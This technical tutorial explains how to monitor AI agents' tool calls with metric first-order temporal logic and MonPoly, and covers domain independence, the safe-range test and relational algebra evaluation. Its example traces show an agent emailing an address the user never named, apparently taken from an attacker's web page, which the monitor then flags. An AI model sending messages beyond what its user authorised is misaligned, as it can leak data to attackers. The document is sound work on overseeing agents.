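# Safe-range and domain-independent rules for AI agents: how to check conditions on values never seen

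## Tool-call rules as formulas over a trace

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that read a mailbox, send a message, move money or delete a file. The people who deploy agents restrict these calls, and many useful restrictions depend on what happened earlier in the session. For example, checking the rule "Send email only to addresses the user mentioned" requires the session's history, because the send call alone does not show whether its address came from the user or from a web page that an attacker wrote.

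Runtime verification checks the record of a running system against a rule written in a formal language. A program called a monitor reads the record and reports every place where the system broke the rule. Researchers developed the method for ordinary software. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe trials of the monitor MonPoly with Nokia, on data from mobile phones, and with Google, on log files of more than 26 billion events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran MonPoly on recorded sessions of AI agents. They concede that a programmer could implement the same checks in hand-written code that remembers past events. They argue for a formal language because the rule becomes one short formula with a fixed meaning, which an existing engine evaluates, while hand-written checks have to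 be written and audited afresh for each application.

Writing rules as formulas creates a problem, because the addresses that a user did not mention form an infinite set and monitors such as MonPoly compute with finite tables. Whether such a monitor can evaluate a rule therefore depends on how the rule is written. Database theorists had the same problem with queries, and two of their notions apply here. A formula is domain-independent if its answer depends only on the values in the data and the formula. It is safe-range if it passes a mechanical test that guarantees domain independence.

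### A session as a trace

A *trace* is the time-ordered record of a session. An agent's trace contains the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results, with their values, but not the model's internal reasoning. Each entry is an event with a name and arguments. In the session below, `mentioned(a)` records that a user message contained the address a, and `send(a)` records that the agent sent an email to a.

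| Time point | Timestamp (seconds) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | `mentioned(ana@corp)`, `mentioned(ben@corp)` |
| 1 | 40 | `send(ana@corp)` |
| 2 | 40 | `send(eve@mail)` |
| 3 | 900 | `send(ben@corp)` |

Five events occupy four time points. A *time point* is a position in the trace, and its *timestamp* is the clock reading there. The two are separate because clocks are coarse. Time points 1 and 2 share the timestamp 40, but their order in the trace still shows that the agent wrote to Ana before Eve. Timestamps can repeat from one time point to the next but never decrease. Agent logs often lack timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues found that the three benchmarks they replayed record only the order of calls, not real timestamps, so time limits can't be checked on those recordings as they stand.

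Events at the same time point have no order. The user named Ana and Ben in a single message, so the two mentions are simultaneous in the trace. This causes an error if the logger puts a tool call and its reply at the same time point and the reply contains an address that is new to the session. The monitor can't determine that the call came first, so it counts the address as already known when the agent made the call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a framework that gives each agent action a single position but keeps the result field unavailable until the tool returns.

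The *domain* is the set of all values that a variable may take. In *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, Basin, Krstić and colleagues assume a single infinite domain that contains the integers, strings and floating-point numbers, but only finitely many events at each time point. There are finitely many real email addresses, because their length is limited, but no computer could list them all, so treating the domain as infinite does no harm.

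### The logic

MonPoly's input language is metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL. *SoK* (2026), a survey of temporal reasoning in intrusion detection, presents it as the last of three logics, each extending the one before. Linear temporal logic describes the order of events, metric temporal logic adds time intervals to the operators, and MFOTL adds variables that range over data, such as file identifiers or, for an agent, addresses and payees. The table shows the parts of MFOTL relevant to tool-call rules in MonPoly's notation, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

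| Formula | True at a time point if |
|---|---|
| `send(a)` | a `send` event with the value a occurs there |
| `NOT φ`, `φ AND ψ`, `φ OR ψ` | as in ordinary logic |
| `φ IMPLIES ψ` | φ is false or ψ is true |
| `EXISTS a. φ` | φ is true for at least one value of a in the domain |
| `FORALL a. φ` | φ is true for every value of a in the domain |
| `ONCE[0,10m] φ` | φ was true there or earlier, at most ten minutes before |
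| `φ SINCE ψ` | ψ was true there or earlier, and φ has been true at every time point after that |
| `EVENTUALLY[0,1h] φ` | φ is true there or later, at most one hour after |
| `ALWAYS φ` | φ is true there and at every later time point |

An operator without an interval has no time limit. Several rows are abbreviations, and some of them contain a negation. `FORALL a. φ` stands for `NOT EXISTS a. NOT φ`, and `φ IMPLIES ψ` stands for `(NOT φ) OR ψ`. A rule written without `NOT` can therefore still contain several negations, and infinitely many values can satisfy a negated formula.

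The two past operators need exact definitions. Write τ(i) for the timestamp of time point i, and let I be a time interval.

- `ONCE[I] φ` is true at i if there is a time point j ≤ i such that τ(i) − τ(j) lies in I and φ is true at j.
- `φ SINCE[I] ψ` is true at i if there is a time point j ≤ i such that τ(i) − τ(j) lies in I, ψ is true at j, and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i.

"Once" is the special case of "since" in which φ is always true. Both definitions allow j = i, so the present time point counts whenever the interval includes zero. In the second definition, φ must hold at every time point after j up to and including the present, but it need not hold at j itself. For example, `(NOT closed(f)) SINCE opened(f)` is meant to be true of the files currently open. If a log records a file's opening and closing at the same time point, the formula is true there, because when j = i there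 is no k at which to check for a closing. The file then counts as open until there is another `closed` event for it at a later time point.

### From a rule to a table of violations

In this notation the rule about addresses reads:

```
ALWAYS FORALL a. (send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a))
```

Kekatos and colleagues state their generic rules in the same shape, with a risky action in place of `send` and an approval in place of `mentioned`. A monitor of the MonPoly type does not evaluate this formula directly, and works instead with its negation. A trace breaks the rule if at some time point there is an address a for which `send(a)` is true and `ONCE mentioned(a)` is false. The monitor visits every time point anyway, so it can drop the outer "always". It also drops the "there is an address" that the negation of "for all" produces, which leaves a as a *free variable*, one that no quantifier binds.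 The result is the *violation formula*:

```
send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)
```

A formula with a free variable can be true for some values and false for others. Its *table* at a time point is the set of values that make it true, with one column for each free variable. Each row in the table of a violation formula is one violation. We drop the quantifier so that the result includes the address as well as the verdict "violated".

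The monitor computes the table from the innermost subformulas outward. It reads the tables for `send(a)` and `mentioned(a)` directly from the events, then applies one table operation for each connective. The run below uses a stricter version of the rule, in which a mention counts for only ten minutes, so the inner formula is `ONCE[0,10m] mentioned(a)`.

| Time point | `send(a)` | `ONCE[0,10m] mentioned(a)` | Violations |
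|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | ana@corp, ben@corp | none |
| 1 | ana@corp | ana@corp, ben@corp | none |
| 2 | eve@mail | ana@corp, ben@corp | eve@mail |
| 3 | ben@corp | empty | ben@corp |

The last column comes from the two before it by an *anti-join*, which keeps the rows of one table that have no match in another. The email to Ben is a violation because the user mentioned him 900 seconds earlier and the limit is 600. Under the original rule, which has no limit, the third column would still contain both addresses at time point 3, and Eve's would be the only violation.

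The monitor fills the third column without rereading the trace. It stores each mentioned address with the timestamp of its latest mention, deletes entries that are too old, and adds new ones. `SINCE` works in a similar way. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presents an algorithm that stores a table for `φ SINCE[I] ψ` in which each row has an age. At every time point, the rows of ψ enter with age zero, and an older row stays only if φ is true of it now and its age is still below the upper limit of `I`. Without an upper limit, no row is removed because of its age, so the memory needed for `ONCE mentioned(a)` can grow in proportion to the trace. This is not a problem for a session of a few hundred calls, but it might be for a monitor that follows all the agents of a large company for a year.

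A monitor may have to wait before it can check a rule that uses "eventually". If an agent must delete every file within an hour of downloading it, the violation formula is `download(f) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,1h] delete(f)`, and the monitor may not reach a verdict on a download until the trace's timestamps are more than an hour past it. MonPoly therefore rejects "eventually" without an upper time limit. At the end of a log file, MonPoly by default adds a final time point with a very late timestamp, which settles all open deadlines as if nothing more happened.

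With the limits in place, each rule of the form "always φ" is a *safety property*, meaning that every violation shows up in some finite beginning of the trace and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. "The agent deletes every downloaded file at some time", with no deadline, is not a safety property, because a file that still exists today could be deleted tomorrow.

### Where the tables become infinite

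At time point 2, the table for `ONCE mentioned(a)` contains two addresses in either version. The table for `NOT ONCE mentioned(a)`, taken by itself, contains every string except those two, including Eve's address. When the domain is infinite, the complement of a finite table is infinite, so a monitor that stores rows cannot store it.

The run above never needed it. The anti-join started from the table for `send(a)`, which had one row, and removed the rows that matched a mention. The positive part of the formula, its *guard*, supplied finitely many candidates, and the negation only removed some of them.

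The monitor loses that protection if it is given the rule without negation. `send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a)` stands for `(NOT send(a)) OR ONCE mentioned(a)`, which at time point 2 is true of every string except Eve's address. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu give an example of such a formula that MonPoly rejects. Their rule limits each bank customer to withdrawals of $10,000 in 30 days, and infinitely many pairs of a sum and a customer satisfy its positive form at every time point. Negating a rule turns a description of permitted behaviour into a list of violations and, in favourable cases, an infinite table into a finite one.

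Not every case is favourable, and a finite final answer is no guarantee. Basin and colleagues gave the example `p(x) AND ONCE[I] NOT q(x)` in their 2008 paper. The whole formula can only be true of values that occur in a p event at the present time point, so its table is finite. A monitor that works from the inside out nevertheless has to compute `ONCE[I] NOT q(x)` first, and that table is infinite. Their repair puts a second copy of the guard inside:

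```
p(x) AND ONCE[I] ((NOT q(x)) AND EVENTUALLY[I] p(x))
```

The added condition doesn't change the formula's meaning. If `p(x)` is true now, then at any earlier time point within the interval I it was true that `p(x)` would hold within I, so the condition excludes nothing that the outer `p(x)` would have kept. Every inner table is now finite, provided that I has an upper limit. However, the formula now has a future operator inside a statement about the past, which few people would write unprompted.

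Negation causes no problem in a formula with no free variables. `NOT EXISTS a. send(a)` is either true or false at each time point, so its table has no columns and contains either one empty row or no rows. Other monitors represent infinite sets as automata instead of lists of rows, so they don't need to restrict negation, but Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu report that this is significantly slower.

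Papers on monitoring call a formula "safe" if its syntax guarantees a finite table. Huerta y Munive (2022), in *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables*, warns against confusing this with a safety property. For example, the rule about addresses is a safety property, but the formula inside its "always" and "for all" is not safe. Conversely, the rule that the agent must eventually delete each downloaded file is not a safety property, but the table of its violations is always finite because it contains only files that the agent downloaded. Neither sense has anything to do with AI safety. The formula `transfer(p)`, whose table lists the payees of the current transfers, is safe in the monitoring sense even if those transfers are fraudulent.

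## Domain independence and the safe-range test

A database at a single moment is like a trace with one time point. It has finitely many rows, and their values come from an infinite domain. Database theorists could therefore study infinite tables without having to deal with time. *Adding Negation*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Databases* (Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu, 1995), uses first-order logic as a query language. A query is a formula with free variables, built from the same parts as MFOTL except for the temporal operators, and its answer is the formula's table. The chapter's examples use the table `movies(title, director, actor)`, which has one row for each actor in each film.

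### Queries whose answers are infinite or unstable

Suppose someone wants the people who did not act in Ingmar Bergman's film *Cries and Whispers* and writes:

```
NOT movies("Cries and Whispers", "Bergman", x)
```

Like `NOT ONCE mentioned(a)`, this formula has an infinite table on every database. The table contains people who never worked with Bergman, but also film titles, telephone numbers and every other string except the names of the film's actors.

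A formula can have an infinite table without any visible negation:

```
movies("Cries and Whispers", "Bergman", x) OR movies(y, "Bergman", "Ullman")
```

Here x stands for an actor in the film and y for a Bergman film with Liv Ullman. Each row of the answer is a pair (x, y) that needs to satisfy only one side of the `OR`. If x is an actor in *Cries and Whispers*, y can be any value.

The textbook's last example is different, because its answer is always finite. It uses a table `r` with two columns:

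```
FORALL y. r(x, y)
```

The query {x | ∀y r(x, y)} returns only values from the first column of `r`, which is finite. Suppose `r` contains only the rows (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 5). If the domain is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, then 3 is paired with every value and the answer is {3}. If the domain also contains 6, the answer is empty, although the database is the same. On an infinite domain the answer is empty for every finite `r`. An agent rule that permits emails only to "people with access to every folder" would have the same fault if "every folder" meant every string, because it would then forbid all emails.

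A finite answer is therefore no proof that the formula is sound. A guard on the free variable doesn't prove it either, as another formula from the chapter shows:

```
r(x) AND EXISTS y. ((NOT r(y)) AND FORALL z. (r(z) OR z = y))
```

The quantified part is true when exactly one value in the domain is missing from `r`. On the domain {1, 2, 3, 4}, the answer is {1, 2, 3} if `r` contains only 1, 2 and 3, and it is empty if `r` contains only 1 and 2 or all four values. The guard `r(x)` keeps the answer finite, but the bound variables y and z still range over the whole domain.

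Giving each column a type does not solve the problem. If x may only be an actor, the answer to the negated query still depends on whether the type contains only the actors in the table or also people who might act one day. If a variable in an agent rule ranges over the company's email addresses, the answer depends on whether that set includes an address that an administrator created this morning. The person who wrote the rule usually can't see this set, and the log doesn't contain it.

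### The definition

Let I be a database and q a query. The *active domain* of q and I is the set of values that occur in the rows of I or as constants in q. For the negated film query, the active domain contains every title, director and actor in the table, plus the constants "Cries and Whispers" and "Bergman".

Now take any set d that includes the active domain, and evaluate q as if no values existed outside d. Free variables take their values from d, and "there is" and "for all" range over d. Write q_d(I) for the answer. The query q is *domain-independent* if

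q_d(I) = q_d′(I)

for every database I and every two such sets d and d′. One pair of sets with different answers is enough to refute domain independence. For `FORALL y. r(x, y)` and the five rows above, d = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and d′ = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} are such a pair.

A domain-independent query has a finite answer. By definition, its answer over the infinite domain equals its answer over the active domain, which is the smallest set allowed. The active domain is finite, so only finitely many rows can be built from its values. A query with a finite answer may still not be domain independent, as the for-all query shows.

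Restricting variables to the active domain makes every answer finite, but an answer can still depend on unrelated data. With this restriction, the disjunction above pairs each actor in *Cries and Whispers* with every value in the database, so a new row about some other film adds rows to the answer. For an agent, `NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` would list every value in the trace except the mentioned addresses. The list would include file names and payment amounts, and almost every tool call would make it longer.

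Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, restrict the quantifiers instead. In their logic, first developed for monitoring Android apps, every "for all" names a kind of event, and its variable takes only the values those events have at the current time point. The monitor therefore never has to check a value it has not seen. The restriction also makes some rules impossible to express. Their example is a condition on all phone numbers *not* in the contact list.

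Any formula can also be evaluated exactly over an infinite domain. Abiteboul and colleagues state a theorem that it is enough to add one new symbol to the active domain for each variable in the query. Each symbol stands for an arbitrary value outside the active domain. In the for-all query, no row of `r` contains a new symbol, so no x is paired with everything and the answer is correctly empty. In the negated film query, a new symbol appears in the answer and represents everyone the database doesn't mention. Raszyk, Basin and colleagues (2022) consider such methods impractical in *Efficient Evaluation of Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries*. Every variable has to range over all the values in the data, so a query with three variables on a log with 10,000 distinct values has a trillion combinations to try.

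### Why no algorithm decides domain independence

No program can accept every domain-independent formula and reject all others. Abiteboul and colleagues credit this result to Di Paola, who published it in 1969. The proof has two steps, and each shows that a program for one problem would yield a program for a harder one.

The first step concerns *finite satisfiability*, which is whether a formula is true on at least one finite database. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm decides this for all first-order formulas. A reduction from Post's correspondence problem shows that it is also undecidable for domain-independent formulas. An instance of Post's problem is a pair of word lists of equal length, such as (01, 1) and (0, 11). A solution is a nonempty sequence of positions that spells the same word from both lists. Here the sequence 1, 2 is a solution, because 01 followed by 1 and 0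 followed by 11 both give 011. No algorithm can tell for every pair of lists whether a solution exists.

For any pair of lists in Post's correspondence problem, one can write a domain-independent formula that is true on a database exactly if the database describes a solution. The database has one row for each letter of the common word. Each row records which row holds the next letter and which entry in each list the letter belongs to. The formula checks that the rows form a proper sequence and that the letters match the entries. A program that decided finite satisfiability for such formulas would therefore solve Post's correspondence problem.

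The second step connects finite satisfiability to domain independence. Let φ be a domain-independent formula without free variables, and let `r` be a table that φ does not mention. Consider the formula:

```
φ AND EXISTS y. NOT r(y)
```

The added part means that some value in the domain is missing from `r`.

- If φ is false on every database, the combined formula is also false on every database, whatever the domain. It is therefore domain-independent.
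- If φ is true on some database, put all the values of its active domain into `r`. This doesn't affect φ. Over the active domain, no value is missing from `r`, so the combined formula is false. Over any larger domain a value is missing, so the formula is true. It is therefore not domain-independent.

So a program that decided domain independence would also decide whether φ is true on some finite database, and the first step shows that no program can do this for every φ.

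Domain independence is undecidable, but a program can confirm that a formula is not domain-independent. It goes through databases and pairs of domains one by one until it finds a database on which the formula gives different answers under the two domains. If the formula is domain-independent, this search never ends. A practical test has to stop, so it must be cautious, accepting only domain-independent formulas and rejecting some of them too.

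### The safe-range test

Database researchers have proposed many such tests. The one in *Adding Negation* is the *safe-range* test, which looks only at the form of the formula. It first brings the formula into a normal form:

1. Rename variables so that no two quantifiers bind the same variable and no variable is both free and bound.
2. Replace `FORALL x. φ` by `NOT EXISTS x. NOT φ`.
3. Replace `φ IMPLIES ψ` by `(NOT φ) OR ψ`.
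4. Push negations inward. `NOT NOT φ` becomes `φ`, `NOT (φ OR ψ)` becomes `(NOT φ) AND (NOT ψ)`, and `NOT (φ AND ψ)` becomes `(NOT φ) OR (NOT ψ)`. Stop when every `NOT` stands directly before an atom or an `EXISTS`.
5. Merge nested uses of the same connective, so that `φ AND (ψ AND χ)` becomes one `AND` with three parts.

None of these steps changes the formula's meaning on any domain. Step 4 stops at `EXISTS` because pushing the negation further would bring back the "for all" that step 2 removed.

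The test then determines which variables each part of the formula *restricts*. A part restricts a variable if it confines the variable to values in the active domain.

| Part of the formula | Variables it restricts |
|---|---|
| an atom such as `movies(t, d, a)` | all variables in the atom |
| `x = "Bergman"` | x |
| `φ AND ψ` | every variable that φ or ψ restricts |
| `φ AND x = y` | the variables that φ restricts; if x or y is one of them, then both x and y |
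| `φ OR ψ` | only the variables that φ and ψ both restrict |
| `NOT φ` | none |
| `EXISTS x. φ` | the variables that φ restricts, without x; if φ does not restrict x, the whole test fails |

The formula is safe-range if the test doesn't fail at an `EXISTS` and the whole formula restricts all its free variables.

The rules follow from how each operator determines its table. A row of `φ AND ψ` has to satisfy both parts, so a finite list of candidates from either part is enough. A row of `φ OR ψ` may satisfy only one part, so both must supply candidates. `NOT φ` excludes values and supplies none. The monitor can check `EXISTS x. φ` by trying values of x only if φ supplies a finite list of them.

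The three film-chapter queries fail in different places:

| Query | Normal form | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| `NOT movies("Cries and Whispers", "Bergman", x)` | the same | `NOT` restricts nothing, so the free variable x is unrestricted |
| `movies("Cries and Whispers", "Bergman", x) OR movies(y, "Bergman", "Ullman")` | the same | the left side restricts only x and the right side only y, so the `OR` restricts neither |
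| `FORALL y. r(x, y)` | `NOT EXISTS y. NOT r(x, y)` | `NOT r(x, y)` does not restrict y, so the test fails at `EXISTS y` |

The same chapter has a query that uses both negation and "for all" and passes. It returns the films whose actors have all worked for Alfred Hitchcock at some time:

```
(EXISTS d, a. movies(t, d, a)) AND
FORALL b. ((EXISTS e. movies(t, e, b)) IMPLIES
           (EXISTS u. movies(u, "Hitchcock", b)))
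```

The first line means that t is a film title in the table. The rest means that every actor b in the film t also acted in some film u by Hitchcock. The normal form is:

```
(EXISTS d, a. movies(t, d, a)) AND
NOT EXISTS b. ((EXISTS e. movies(t, e, b)) AND
               NOT EXISTS u. movies(u, "Hitchcock", b))
```

We apply the rules from the inside out. The atom about Hitchcock restricts u and b. `EXISTS u` removes u, and the `NOT` before it discards b, so the last line restricts nothing. `EXISTS e. movies(t, e, b)` restricts t and b, and the `AND` keeps both. The test therefore does not fail at `EXISTS b`, which removes b and leaves t. The `NOT` in front of `EXISTS b` then discards t. The first line of the query still restricts t, the only free variable, so the query is safe-range.

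Someone who thinks of t as a film may leave out the first line as redundant. Nothing then restricts t, so the query correctly fails the safe-range test. A string that is not a film title has no actors in the table, so the condition that all its actors worked for Hitchcock is vacuously true. The shortened query therefore returns the right films and also every value in the domain that is not a title.

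As a rule of thumb, the "for all" in `FORALL y. (φ IMPLIES ψ)` does not make the test fail if φ restricts y and the test finds no failure inside φ or ψ. However, the formula never restricts its own free variables, so another part of the rule must restrict them.

### Codd's theorem

Every safe-range formula is domain-independent. Abiteboul and colleagues prove this by translating the formula into *relational algebra*, a set of operations on finite tables that select rows, remove columns, join two tables, or take their union or difference. Each operation uses only the rows it receives, so its result can't depend on values that don't appear in those rows.

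The translation also works in the other direction. According to Raszyk and colleagues, Codd's 1972 theorem means that relational algebra can express every domain-independent query. Logicians had known a version of it much earlier. Together with the translation of safe-range formulas, Codd's theorem means that domain-independent formulas, safe-range formulas and relational algebra all express the same queries. Relational algebra is also the mathematical basis of SQL, the standard language of commercial databases.

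By the theorem, every domain-independent rule has a safe-range version, even if the test rejects the rule as first written. A program can produce this version by adding a condition to every variable that requires its value to occur somewhere in the data or in the formula. This condition is itself an ordinary formula. If the original rule was domain-independent, the new rule has the same meaning. Otherwise, the meaning changes, and because of the undecidability result, no program can always warn the author. The added conditions also make evaluation slow. It is usually better for the author to find a guard that belongs to the rule's subject, such as the recipients of the current email.

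### Evaluable formulas

Some of the formulas that the safe-range test rejects are harmless in a way that a finer test can detect. Van Gelder and Topor studied the *evaluable* formulas, a larger class that an algorithm can also recognize, and showed how to translate them into relational algebra. An exercise in *Adding Negation*, taken from their work, uses a table `uses` of the parts needed in each project and a table `supplies` of the parts available from each supplier. The following formula has no free variables and means that some supplier offers every part that project 100 uses:

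```
EXISTS s. FORALL p. (uses(100, p) IMPLIES supplies(s, p))
```

In normal form, the formula under `EXISTS s` begins with `NOT`, which restricts no variables, so the formula fails the safe-range test. It is still domain-independent. If project 100 uses at least one part, any s that satisfies the condition must occur in the table `supplies`. If it uses no parts, every s satisfies the condition, so the formula is true on every domain.

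The finer test examines each alternative separately. Written without the implication, the inner condition is `(NOT uses(100, p)) OR supplies(s, p)`. The variable s has to be restricted only in the alternatives that mention it, and `supplies(s, p)` restricts it. The alternative without s has the same truth value for every supplier, so checking it doesn't require a list of suppliers. This works only because `EXISTS s` reduces the result to true or false. If s is left free to get the suppliers' names, the formula is not domain-independent, because when project 100 uses no parts, the answer contains every value in the domain.

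In their textbook, Abiteboul and colleagues described the evaluable formulas as belonging to the most general syntactic class then known to guarantee domain independence. Later work also evaluates formulas outside this class when the answer is finite on the data at hand, a property called *relative safety*.

### Relational algebra normal form

A safe-range formula has a finite table, but its subformulas may still have infinite ones. A program that works from the inside out needs the stronger condition that it can evaluate each part separately. Consider a formula about who may handle a support ticket, in which Ana may handle all tickets and the other staff only urgent ones. It has the same structure as one of the textbook's exercises:

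```
(p = "ana" OR urgent(t)) AND staff(p) AND ticket(t)
```

The formula is safe-range because `staff(p)` restricts p and `ticket(t)` restricts t. The `OR` restricts neither variable. By itself it is true of Ana paired with any value whatever, and of any value whatever paired with an urgent ticket. The remedy is to move the guards into both alternatives:

```
(p = "ana" AND staff(p) AND ticket(t)) OR
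(urgent(t) AND staff(p) AND ticket(t))
```

Suppose the staff are Ana and Ben, the tickets are 1 and 2, and only ticket 2 is urgent. The first alternative gives the pairs (ana, 1) and (ana, 2), and the second gives (ana, 2) and (ben, 2). Their union has three rows, and the table produced at each step is finite.

A formula is in *relational algebra normal form* if it is safe-range and each subformula restricts all its own free variables, apart from two exceptions. A negation only has to satisfy the condition for the formula under its `NOT`, and an `AND` doesn't have to satisfy it separately. Abiteboul and colleagues reach this form with three rewriting steps, which move guards into an `OR`, into an `EXISTS` or into a `NOT EXISTS`. In the last case the guard must also stay outside. For example, the variable y is unrestricted inside the `EXISTS` here:

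```
r(x, y) AND NOT EXISTS z. (s(z) AND NOT t(y, z))
```

The rewritten formula has a copy of the guard inside:

```
r(x, y) AND NOT EXISTS z. (r(x, y) AND s(z) AND NOT t(y, z))
```

Copying the guard doesn't change the meaning, because `φ AND NOT ψ` is equivalent to `φ AND NOT (φ AND ψ)`. Moving it instead would make the formula true of all pairs not in `r`. Rules that require every recipient to be cleared for every document have this structure.

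Once a formula is in this form, each connective corresponds to one table operation. `AND` is a join, `OR` is a union and `EXISTS` removes a column. `AND NOT` is an anti-join, which requires every column of the negated table to also occur in the table to its left. The program must therefore evaluate the positive parts of an `AND` before the negated ones.

Copying guards can make a formula slow to evaluate. In the rewritten formula, `r(x, y)` and `s(z)` share no variable, so their join pairs every row of `r` with every row of `s`. If each table has a thousand rows, the join has a million. For some formulas of this kind, Raszyk and colleagues avoid the large join by counting matching rows.

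### Formulas over a trace

Bauer and colleagues note that many earlier monitors for first-order rules require the rule to be domain-independent. The idea came to monitoring from research on temporal databases, in which every row has a time. Chomicki showed how to check integrity constraints on such databases without keeping the whole history. In 2008, Basin and colleagues extended his approach to formulas that combine past operators with time-limited future ones.

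Their algorithm keeps a table for each temporal subformula. Replacing each subformula with the name of its table leaves an ordinary database query. For example, the violation formula `send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` becomes `send(a) AND NOT m(a)`, where `m` contains the addresses mentioned so far. The atom `send(a)` restricts `a`, so the query is safe-range.

This replacement is correct only if the new table is finite. In the earlier example, `p(x) AND ONCE[I] NOT q(x)`, the table is infinite, but the resulting query, `p(x) AND m(x)`, still passes the safe-range test. The safe-range condition must therefore also apply below the temporal operator.

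Basin and colleagues generalize the database notion to *temporal domain independence*. If a formula has this property and all its future operators have an upper time limit, its table at each time point is finite and contains only constants from the formula and values from some finite prefix of the trace. If the formula has only past operators, the prefix up to the current time point is enough. With `EVENTUALLY[0,1h]`, the prefix may also have to include the events of the following hour.

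The monitor requires temporal domain independence of the whole formula, every subformula that begins with a temporal operator, and every formula directly under such an operator. This is less strict than relational algebra normal form, in which nearly every subformula must be finite by itself. The parts between the temporal operators form a single database query, which the database can rearrange freely. Before the check, the method tries to rewrite the formula, for example by copying a guard inward under a temporal operator. The check is syntactic and therefore conservative. The monitor can evaluate any formula that passes, but a formula that fails may still be temporal domain independent.

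The active domain also limits the monitor's memory. Basin and colleagues prove that the number of stored rows is at most a polynomial in the number of distinct values seen so far, however long the trace is. The degree of the polynomial is the largest number of columns in any of the monitor's tables. For `ONCE mentioned(a)` without a time limit, the monitor needs one row for each distinct address, so it stores ten rows even if a user names the same ten addresses a thousand times.

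The proof assumes a limit on how many successive time points can share a timestamp. Without such a limit, a rule with a deadline in the future can make the monitor keep a table for every time point until the clock advances. This could happen if an agent log's missing timestamps were all filled in with the same value. A rule that allows one hour for deleting a file would then never reach its deadline, and the stored tables would grow with every call.

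## "Send only to addresses the user mentioned"

This rule contains one negation and one past operator, so it is a convenient first case for a real monitor. MonPoly reads three files. The signature file declares the events and the types of their arguments, here `mentioned(string)` and `send(string)`. The formula file holds the rule, and the log file holds the trace:

```
@0  mentioned (ana)
@40 send (ana)
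@55 send (eve)
```

Each line is one time point and begins with its timestamp in seconds. First names stand for the addresses. The user mentions Ana, and the agent writes to her and then to Eve, whom the user never mentioned. Without a log file, MonPoly reads lines in the same format from standard input, so another program can pass it the events of a running session.

A chat log contains messages, not lists of addresses, so a separate program has to extract the `mentioned` events. Basin and colleagues report in their retrospective that they needed a non-trivial mapping for a similar step, turning the detailed JSON records of the Internet Computer, a distributed network that runs web applications, into events for MonPoly. For the address rule, the program also has to convert each address to a consistent spelling, because the monitor treats `Ana@corp` and `ana@corp` as different strings, and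 a mention of one doesn't permit an email to the other.

### Three formulations

Three formulas come to mind for this rule:

```
NOT ONCE mentioned(a)
send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a)
send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)
```

The negation alone describes the addresses that are off limits. The implication is the English rule without its "always" and "for all". The last line is the violation formula. On the log above, they have these tables:

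| Time point | `NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` | `send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a)` | `send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | every value except ana | every value | empty |
| 1 | every value except ana | every value | empty |
| 2 | every value except ana | every value except eve | eve |

The negation alone doesn't depend on what the agent does. Its table contains Eve from the start, 55 seconds before the agent writes to her, along with every other string the user hasn't typed. The implication is true of every value that doesn't break the rule at the present time point, including every value the agent sends nothing to. Its table is the complement of the violation formula's table, so whenever one is finite, the other is infinite.

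MonPoly rejects both the negation alone and the implication before it reads the log, because its check examines only the formula. It accepts the violation formula because `send(a)` guards the negation.

If the author puts `EXISTS a.` in front of the violation formula, MonPoly still accepts it, but the table has no columns, so the output gives time point 2 without Eve's name. If the author puts `ALWAYS` in front of the rule, MonPoly has to reject it, because `ALWAYS` looks into the future without a time limit.

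### The evaluation, step by step

Basin and colleagues explain the algorithm on a formula with the same structure, `p(x) AND NOT ONCE[0,3] q(x)`. Applied to the address rule, their procedure does the following at each time point:

1. Read the rows of `mentioned(a)` from the events.
2. Update the stored table for `ONCE mentioned(a)`. Without a time limit, this only adds rows.
3. Read the rows of `send(a)`.
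4. Compute the anti-join of the `send` rows with the stored table.
5. Output the result if it has any rows.

| Time point | `mentioned(a)` | Stored table for `ONCE mentioned(a)` | `send(a)` | Anti-join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ana | ana | empty | no row to check; result empty |
| 1 | empty | ana | ana | ana has a match and drops out; result empty |
| 2 | empty | ana | eve | eve has no match and stays; result eve |

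MonPoly's output for this log is a single line:

```
@55. (time-point 2): (eve)
```

The two tables of an anti-join don't need the same columns. Suppose the log also records each email's subject, as `send(a, s)`. The formula `send(a, s) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` then compares a two-column table with a one-column table. Schneider and Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, define the anti-join for such tables. They fill missing columns with blanks, so a mention of Ana becomes the row (ana, blank). Two rows combine if they agree wherever both have a value. The anti-join removes a left row if combining it with some right row gives the same left row back. For example, (ana, "Minutes") combined with (ana, blank) gives (ana, "Minutes"), so the anti-join removes the email to Ana. The row (eve, "Invoice") doesn't combine with any row on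 the right, so it stays.

Extra columns on the left are often useful. Tables are sets, so two emails to Eve at the same time point produce only one row of `send(a)`. If the logger adds an identifier for each call, the output contains one row for each forbidden email.

An extra column on the right doesn't work. In a group chat, the logger might record who mentioned an address, as `mentioned(u, a)`. The formula `send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(u, a)` is then true of Ana paired with every u who did not mention her, which is an infinite table even if Kim did mention her. The intended formula hides the extra variable first:

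```
send(a) AND NOT ONCE EXISTS u. mentioned(u, a)
```

### A mention and a send at the same time point

Suppose the log continues with a fourth line that contains two events:

```
@90 mentioned (dan) send (dan)
```

The stored table grows to ana and dan in step 2, before the anti-join in step 4. Dan therefore has a match, and the monitor reports nothing. This agrees with the definition of `ONCE`, which includes the present time point. If the logger puts the two events on separate lines, the verdict depends on their order:

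| Log | Violation |
|---|---|
| mention first, then send | none |
| both at one time point | none |
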